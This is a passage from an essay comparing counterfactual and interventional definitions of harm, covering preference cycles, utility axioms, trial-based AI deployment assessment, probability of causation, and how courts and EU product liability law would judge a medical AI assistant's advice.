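This weakens one argument for harm aversion, since its supporters can't simply appeal to medical tradition. But the judgement that treatment 1 is better than treatment 2 doesn't depend on who coined the phrase. And if patients should decide, some may dread being killed by a treatment more than dying of the disease. Koch and colleagues similarly say that statisticians should find the best decision for a given utility and leave the choice of utility to the person who has to decide.

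### Three treatments in a circle

The roulette player may be foolish, but he isn't inconsistent, because he can refuse the safer gun every time. A person who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C has a more serious problem, because her preferences are inconsistent. She is open to what economists call a money pump, in which she pays a small fee for each swap and ends up with what she had at the start, minus the fees.

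Sawant and Stensrud obtain such a cycle from their tuberculosis example. They rank six results from worst to best:

| Treatment | Possible results, with their rank | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1) | 1/6 |
| None | Latent disease (4) | 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant disease (2) | 1/2 |
| Strong antibiotics | Cured, with side effects (5) | 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant disease (3) | 5/6 |
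| Weak antibiotics | Cured, without side effects (6) | 1/6 |

The doctor starts with no treatment and switches whenever at least as many patients would gain as would lose. Strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off only if she gets extensively drug-resistant disease and would otherwise have kept latent disease. Half of patients get the resistant disease, but up to a sixth of all patients may be people who get it and would otherwise have died. The share of patients who lose is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2. The same reasoning gives the other ranges:

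| Switch | Gain | Lose | Gain, if independent | Lose, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to strong | 50–67% | 33–50% | 58% | 42% |
| Strong to weak | 50–67% | 33–50% | 58% | 42% |
| Weak to none | 67–83% | 17–33% | 69% | 31% |

After making all three switches, the doctor is back on the treatment she started with. Sawant and Stensrud got the idea from a set of trick dice that behave the same way. If we number the faces of three dice 1-4-4-4-4-4, 2-2-2-5-5-5 and 3-3-3-3-3-6, the second usually beats the first, the third usually beats the second, and the first usually beats the third.

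The cycle occurs under a plausible coupling, in which healthier patients tend to do better on every treatment. The switches to strong and then to weak antibiotics become ties only if the outcomes are perfectly negatively correlated.

Sawant and Stensrud also consider rules that count each loser w times as heavily as each gainer. If w is above 2, strong antibiotics never pass the test. If w is between 1 and 2, whether they pass depends on the coupling. All three switches in the cycle pass for any w below 1.4 if outcomes are independent, and for any w below 2 if outcomes are as positively correlated as possible. So moderate harm aversion allows the cycle, and strong harm aversion prevents it by keeping the doctor from treating anybody.

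Sawant and Stensrud say the problem arises because this kind of rule ignores the size of gains and losses. It counts a patient who escapes death by taking strong antibiotics the same as one who would be cured by either drug but avoids nausea by taking the weak one. They note that the problem can't arise if the only outcomes are survival and death, because then every gain is the same size.

An interventionist who averages utilities gets a ranking with no cycle, but the ranking depends on the utilities. The two sets of utilities in section 3 rank the three treatments in opposite orders, and Sawant and Stensrud say that other sets that respect the agreed order of the six results can produce any ranking of the treatments.

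### What the axioms show

The usual test of consistency comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944, they showed that a person acts as if she were maximizing expected utility if her preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** She can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, she likes p at least as much as r.
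- **Independence.** If she prefers p to q, she also prefers a mixture of p and r to a mixture of q and r in the same proportions.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.

Gelman and Mikhaeil say that utilities which depend on what would have happened violate this theory. Koch and colleagues answer that whether they do depends on how the gambles are defined. The usual theory defines them over what actually happens to the patient. Koch and colleagues define them over complete patient records, which list the patient's features, the action taken, and her outcome under every possible action. They prove that preferences between these gambles meet the four conditions if and only if they maximize the expected value of some counterfactual utility. Harm-penalized utility with a fixed default is one example.

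The proof applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to a larger set of outcomes, so it is as sound as the original theorem. It shows that harm aversion need not be illogical. But it does very little to show whether harm aversion is reasonable, because any way of assigning numbers to records is coherent by the same standard, including one with a negative λ, which would make an agent *seek* harm.

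Koch and colleagues also identify the axiom that separates the two sides, which says that outcomes under actions not taken are irrelevant. Adding it leaves only ordinary utilities. Anyone who accepts it must be indifferent between giving the drug from section 1 if it affects nobody and giving it if it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. A weaker axiom requires indifference only when the outcome distribution under *every* action is the same, and it leaves the additive utilities from section 6. Survival is 50% with and without the drug in both cases, so a harm-averse doctor must reject the weaker axiom too. Her critics need to show that she should be indifferent between the two cases, which the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern don't imply.

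Koch and colleagues criticize averaging chances first by the same standard, because it can break independence. Suppose a drug saves everybody in one population and kills everybody in another. In a mixture of 40% from the first and 60% from the second, the drug lowers survival from 60% to 40%. Under Koch and colleagues' version of the averaged rule, giving the drug scores zero in the mixture, just as it does in the population where it kills everybody, so the 40% whom it saves add nothing to the score.

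They also object that a rule written for life and death can be applied to chances in between in more than one way. For outcomes of 0 and 1, the roulette rule is the same as 0.5(1 − y_0)y_1 − y_0(1 − y_1). Putting the chances 5/6 and 6/7 into this formula gives −1/21 again, so the player keeps the deadlier gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore need a reason to weight the difference between the chances instead. One is available, since no player's chances get worse when he switches, but deciding that this means no harm is a moral judgement that doesn't follow from the original rule.

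### Regret and the Allais paradox

Koch and colleagues also argue that real people have counterfactual preferences, citing a version of the Allais paradox as evidence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most people also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of winning divided by four, so no utility that depends only on the money received can explain both choices.

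Regret can explain them. Someone who turns down a certain $3,000 and wins nothing will feel foolish, while someone who loses a long shot can tell herself that she would probably have lost the other one too. Koch and colleagues use a formula by David Bell, which adds to each payment y a term for how it compares with the payment y′ from the other gamble:

y + 1 − e^(−k(y − y′))

If the gambles are independent and k is at least 0.003, the formula reproduces both choices. At k = 0.003, the penalty for winning nothing is about 8,100 points when the other gamble would have paid $3,000, and about 163,000 points when it would have paid $4,000. Each dollar is worth one point, so these penalties are much larger than the missed winnings.

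The example shows that counterfactual utilities can describe how people choose, which is all Koch and colleagues claim, but it doesn't show that people choose well. A gambler's regret about her own decision also differs from a doctor's concern for a patient she has made worse off.

### Does the larger space remove the circle?

The tuberculosis cycle disappears if the options are complete records, because "strong antibiotics when the alternative was no treatment" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative was weak antibiotics" are then different options. This is correct, but it doesn't help the patient, who has still paid three fees and is back where she started.

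Koch and colleagues accept that comparing treatments two at a time can produce cycles among them. To choose the best of the three, they recommend scoring them all together. Suppose a treatment gets one point for each alternative it beats in a given patient. If outcomes are independent, the average scores are 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak antibiotics, so the doctor leaves her patients untreated.

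But if weak antibiotics didn't exist, she would prefer strong antibiotics to no treatment, by 58% to 42%. Her choice between these two options depends on whether weak antibiotics are available, even though she ranks weak antibiotics last. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences can depend on the other options.

The definition in *Quantifying Harm* is open to a similar complaint. It implies that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, but that it would harm nobody if the only alternative were no treatment.

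### Fixed and moving defaults

Harm-penalized utility avoids both problems if the default is fixed. Once we have chosen the default, the causal model and λ, each action gets a single number, so the ranking of actions can't contain a cycle. A new treatment doesn't change these numbers unless it becomes the default. Even a rule that only counts gainers and losers can't produce a cycle if it always compares with the same default.

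In Sawant and Stensrud's example, the default changes over time because they measure harm against the current standard of care. Once doctors adopt strong antibiotics, the next trial compares weak antibiotics with strong ones. Medicine often works this way, so it is fair to ask what happens to Richens and colleagues' rule if its default changes in the same way.

Their rule accepts a switch only if it raises expected utility by more than λ times the expected harm. Every accepted switch therefore raises expected utility, so a series of them can never return to its starting point. An agent that would switch from A to B and from B to C would also switch directly from A to C. The direct switch raises expected utility by as much as the two steps combined, and its expected harm is at most the sum of theirs, because a person's loss from the direct switch can't exceed the sum of her losses in the two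 steps. This assumes that the agent uses the same utilities, λ and causal model throughout.

The tuberculosis cycle therefore needs both a moving default and a rule that ignores, or nearly ignores, the size of gains and losses. Sawant and Stensrud's definition of counterfactual harm gives such a rule, but Richens and colleagues' definition doesn't, because it measures harm by the utility lost.

A moving default does cause another problem for Richens and colleagues. If we use the ranks from 1 to 6 as utilities, all three tuberculosis treatments have an average of 3.5. With independent outcomes and λ = 1, their scores are:

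| Treatment | Default: none | Default: strong | Default: weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.67 | 2.81 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2.67 | 3.50 | 2.67 |
| Weak antibiotics | 2.81 | 2.67 | 3.50 |

Each treatment ranks first when it is the default, so three hospitals with the same patients, data and λ would each keep their current treatment. This does little damage here because the treatments are equally good on average. It does more when one option is better, as in roulette, where a player with λ = 1 keeps the number of chambers they start with, whether six or seven.

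The hospitals would agree if they all measured harm against no treatment, but a shared default isn't enough for the roulette players. If both measure harm against the six-chamber gun, the player who already holds the safer gun will want to swap it for the deadlier one.

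## Judging an AI agent before and after it acts

Measuring harm requires a default action for comparison, and who chooses it depends on what the judgement is for. A company that builds an AI medical assistant has to decide what to train it to pursue, and a hospital has to decide whether to use it. If a patient dies after her doctor follows its advice, her family and perhaps a court will want to know whether the assistant harmed her.

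The company and the hospital have to choose before anyone knows the patients' outcomes. The court knows what happened to the patient and has to compare it with an outcome that didn't happen. An argument that works for judging a choice beforehand may therefore fail for judging it afterward, and vice versa.

### What to train an agent to pursue

The best argument for putting counterfactual harm into the assistant's objective comes from Richens and colleagues' theorem on objectives that score only actual outcomes. The designer can't write a suitable penalty in advance for every treatment, but an assistant with a good causal model could apply the same harm penalty to new and old drugs.

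The best argument for training on actual outcomes is that follow-up records can reveal a mistaken estimate of survival, but not a mistaken estimate of counterfactual harm. Searching for harmless drugs makes mistakes about harm more likely. Suppose twenty drugs each raise survival from 50% to 80%, and that for every hundred patients treated, each drug kills ten who would have lived without it. A trial of any one drug would show only that this number is between 0 and 20. If the assistant's estimates are spread evenly over that range, the lowest of the twenty will average about 1. A harm-averse assistant will recommend the drug with that estimate, which does about ten times as much harm as estimated. With a hundred drugs, the lowest estimate would average only 0.2. An assistant trained on survival also tends to pick drugs whose benefits it has overestimated, but doctors will then see more deaths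 than they expected, and the company can retrain it. The argument has less force if the estimates of harm come from laboratory work on how each drug acts.

### Whether to deploy a system

The best argument for using the interventional standard before deployment is that researchers can measure what they need in a trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that somebody could misuse. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers.

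Four people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence. On one of those tasks, growing human cells, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

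The trial measures a difference between two groups, which is an interventional quantity. People who assess AI systems for danger often call such an effect "counterfactual uplift", because they want to know what someone could do with a model that they couldn't do without it. But nobody in the trial learned to grow cells both with a model and without one. Even if we take the two success rates for that task as exact, the models may have helped 13.5% of people and hindered nobody, or helped 44.7% and hindered 31.2%.

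Potential victims of a biological weapon have reason to care how many people can produce a virus, but not whether those are the same people who could have done it without an AI model. So an assessor worried about biological weapons doesn't need to know whether they are the same people.

A quantity that a trial can identify may still be hard to estimate. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. But so few people in either group finished the core sequence that, given the data, the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, and it covers only models from mid-2025. A larger trial with newer models could fix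 these problems, but no trial of this kind would reveal the coupling.

The case for using counterfactual harm is stronger when the people at risk are the system's own users. Suppose a hospital's doctors prescribe treatment 1, and the hospital replaces them with a cheaper assistant that prescribes treatment 2 to everyone. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment. In Richens and colleagues' model, 16 patients in every hundred die who would have lived under the old system, and another 16 live who would have died. The best argument for the counterfactual standard is that the hospital has exchanged some patients' lives for others' to save money, and comparing survival rates would not show this.

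An interventionist can answer that no patient had any reason to object beforehand, since each had an 80% chance of survival under both systems. She can also say that the counterfactual standard favours the existing system, as it did for the roulette player. If patients' outcomes under the doctors and under an assistant are independent, a hospital with a harm aversion λ of 1 would keep its doctors unless the assistant raised survival to about 89%. It would turn down an assistant that raised survival to 85%, even though that would save five more patients in every hundred.

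### Effects of causes and causes of effects

After a patient has died, her doctor can no longer use recovery rates to choose her treatment. Her family wants an explanation, and even critics of counterfactuals partly accept their use for that purpose.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, develop a distinction that John Stuart Mill drew in 1843. They illustrate it with a 2014 lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. A woman called Juanita who is deciding whether to take Lipitor needs to know her chance of developing diabetes with it and without it. This is a question about the effects of causes, and a good trial can answer it. If she took the drug for three years and now has diabetes, she may ask whether Lipitor caused it, which is a question about the causes of effects. Juanita already knows that she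 took the drug and that she is ill, but not how the two are connected, so statisticians have no unknown event left to predict.

Dawid and Musio argue that counterfactuals are unnecessary for studying the effects of causes but needed to analyse the causes of effects. Dawid still doesn't concede that Juanita's question has a definite answer. In *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), Dawid, Musio and Fienberg write that counterfactual reasoning appears unavoidable in such cases, and that its answers typically depend on arbitrary, untestable assumptions.

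Even the question can be ambiguous. Juanita took 80 mg of Lipitor a day for three years. We could compare that with taking none, taking 40 mg, or stopping after two years, and she might have developed diabetes in some of these cases but not in others.

The choice of what to compare an outcome with is sometimes a matter of policy. Several governments sued tobacco companies for hiding the dangers of smoking, and asked for the extra cost to their health services. Because smokers tend to die early, a defendant could argue that smoking had saved the health services money. Dawid and colleagues report that courts usually refused to hear this defence. The courts compared the actual costs with those in an imaginary world where people smoked less and were healthier as a result, but lived exactly as long as they really did. No decision open to the companies could have produced that world, because honest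 warnings would also have lengthened people's lives. The courts chose this comparison because they thought it a fair basis for compensation.

### What a trial can tell us about one injury

A trial can at least limit the possible values of the probability of causation. In Dawid and colleagues' example, 30% of headaches go away within half an hour if people take aspirin, and 12% do if they don't. Ann took aspirin and her headache went away. The probability of causation is the probability that her headache would have stayed if she hadn't taken the aspirin.

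Out of a hundred people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 would recover without it. At most 12 of the 30 would have recovered anyway, so aspirin caused at least 18 of the 30 recoveries, or 60%. It may have caused all 30, if the 12 who would recover without aspirin are among the 70 who don't recover with it. Ann's probability of causation is therefore between 60% and 100%.

In general, write R_1 for how often an outcome occurs with a drug and R_0 for how often it occurs without it. If the person is like the people in the trial, and her decision to take the drug reveals nothing about how she would respond, then her probability of causation PC satisfies

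max{0, 1 − R_0/R_1} ≤ PC ≤ min{1, (1 − R_0)/R_1}

The formula also applies to injuries. If a drug more than doubles the risk of a disease, R_0/R_1 is below a half, so PC is above 50% for a patient who took the drug and developed the disease. A civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities could then find that the drug caused the patient's disease.

The reverse doesn't hold. If the drug raises the risk from 10% to 15%, PC is at least a third but could be as high as 100%. A court that rejects the claim because the risk hasn't doubled may therefore be rejecting a claim that is very probably true.

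Dawid and colleagues apply this reasoning to benfluorex, a diabetes drug that French authorities withdrew because of damage to heart valves. In a study of over a million diabetic patients, those who took it went to hospital with valve disease 3.1 times as often as those who didn't. If we accept that ratio, PC is at least 68% for a patient with valve disease who took the drug. At 2.4, the lower end of the study's margin of error, PC is at least 58%. But the patients weren't in a randomized trial, and the researchers made only fairly crude adjustments for differences between the groups, so a defendant could dispute the ratio.

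More detailed data can narrow the interval, but they may help only one side. If a drug acts entirely through one intermediate step, researchers can study how often the drug triggers the step and how often the step leads to the disease. Dawid and Musio report that if nobody observed whether the step occurred in the claimant, these data lower the upper limit on PC but do not change the lower limit. A claimant who must show that PC exceeds 50% needs the lower limit to rise, so this evidence can only help the defendant.

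### How courts decide without knowing

Courts usually ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's action. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) gives the example of Anders, who developed heart inflammation after a vaccination. Under the but-for test, the vaccine caused his illness if he would not have become ill without it. Richens and colleagues use the same comparison to define harm.

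Sarvet and Stensrud think American malpractice law may rely less on counterfactuals than it seems to. On one interpretation, a doctor is liable only if somebody could have determined, at the time of treatment, that the patient would come to harm with the treatment and not without it. This is certain only if every patient with the same known features would have the bad outcome if treated and none would have it if untreated. Each condition concerns the outcomes of a single action, so a trial could establish both.

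The argument depends on the law requiring certainty. If a court requires only that causation be more likely than not, the two standards differ again. For the drug that raises a risk from 10% to 15%, a clinical trial can't show whether the probability of causation (PC) is above or below 50%.

Courts can avoid some of these problems by first asking whether a doctor met the standard of care that applied when she acted. They can answer this from what she knew, or should have known, about the results of each treatment. If she met the standard, they don't need to decide what would have happened to her patient if she had acted differently.

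Legislators can also remove the need to prove carelessness, as the European Union has done for defective products with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was at fault. A product is generally defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the directive covers software and treats the providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

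The claimant still has to prove a causal link, and the manufacturer may hold the evidence. Article 9 allows courts to order a defendant to disclose evidence. Article 10 allows them to presume, in some circumstances, that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, for example when the defendant fails to disclose evidence. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. A presumption provides no new evidence about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but it means that the manufacturer, rather than the claimant, loses when neither can prove its case.

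The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law, although a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Member states had until the same date to write the rules into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts.

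The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules.

### A death after treatment 2

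Suppose a medical assistant recommends treatment 2, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted.

Under the interventional standard, the assistant did no harm if its recommendation was at least as good as the alternatives for patients with her known features. In the trials, as many patients survived on treatment 2 as on treatment 1, and more than without treatment, so the assistant did no interventionist harm. It would have done harm if her records had mentioned the allergy and researchers had already known that it was fatal.

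To apply the counterfactual standard, we have to ask whether this patient would have lived if the assistant had acted differently. We can't tell from the trials, because by the formula for PC, the probability of causation could be anything from 0 to 100%, whether we compare treatment 2 with no treatment or with treatment 1.

Later evidence could settle the probability of causation. Suppose a laboratory develops a test for the allergy and uses it on stored blood from everyone in the old trials. It finds that all the allergic patients given treatment 2 died, while 50% of those left untreated and 80% of those given treatment 1 survived. The probability of causation is then 50% if the court compares treatment 2 with no treatment, and 80% if the comparison is with treatment 1.

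The parties will therefore argue about the default action. Because the assistant only gave advice, a third possibility is the choice the doctor would have made without it. Hospital records might show that she gives treatment 1 to 70% of similar patients and treatment 2 to the rest. If her choice doesn't depend on who is allergic, the probability that the patient would have lived without the assistant is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

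| What the court compares with | Who might argue for it | Chance she would have lived, from the trials alone | The same, after the blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | The assistant's maker | 0–100% | 50% |
| Treatment 1 | The patient's family | 0–100% | 80% |
| The doctor's own choice | The hospital | 0–70% | 56% |

The family can prove causation on the balance of probabilities with either of the last two comparisons, but narrowly fails with the first. A court need not measure harm against no treatment, even if the maker trained the assistant to do so.

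The blood tests could show that the assistant's advice probably killed the patient, but not that the advice was bad when the assistant gave it, because the tests didn't exist then. The family could still claim under the directive, which doesn't require fault. They would first have to show that the assistant was defective, and the maker would point out that the recommended treatment did as well as any other in the trials. The family would have a much better case if the assistant had overlooked an allergy in the patient's records. The natural comparison would then be with an assistant that read the records properly. Investigators could rerun a saved copy of the assistant with the allergy clearly marked to see whether it would have recommended treatment 1, though this would not show how she would have responded to that treatment.

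If the court finds a defect but has only the original trials, its decision depends on who has to prove causation. Suppose the court uses treatment 1 as the comparison, and twenty families sue, one for each death in a hundred patients. If the families have to prove causation, they all lose, and in Richens and colleagues' model those rulings would be wrong in 16 of the 20 cases. If the court presumes causation and the maker can't disprove it, the families all win, which would be wrong in four cases. But the trial results would be the same if the two treatments failed in exactly the same patients, and then the presumption would be wrong in all 20 cases. Legislators may still prefer the presumption because the maker is better placed to run tests that could settle the question.

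The court also has to define the injury. Dawid and Musio point out that everybody dies eventually, so we can't say that someone would never have died but for a treatment. Suppose the allergic reaction kills within an hour, and the disease takes weeks. Nobody who goes untreated dies within the hour, so the trials show that treatment 2 caused the patient's death that day, even if the disease would have killed her a month later. But to set compensation, the court still has to estimate whether she lost a few weeks of life or several decades.
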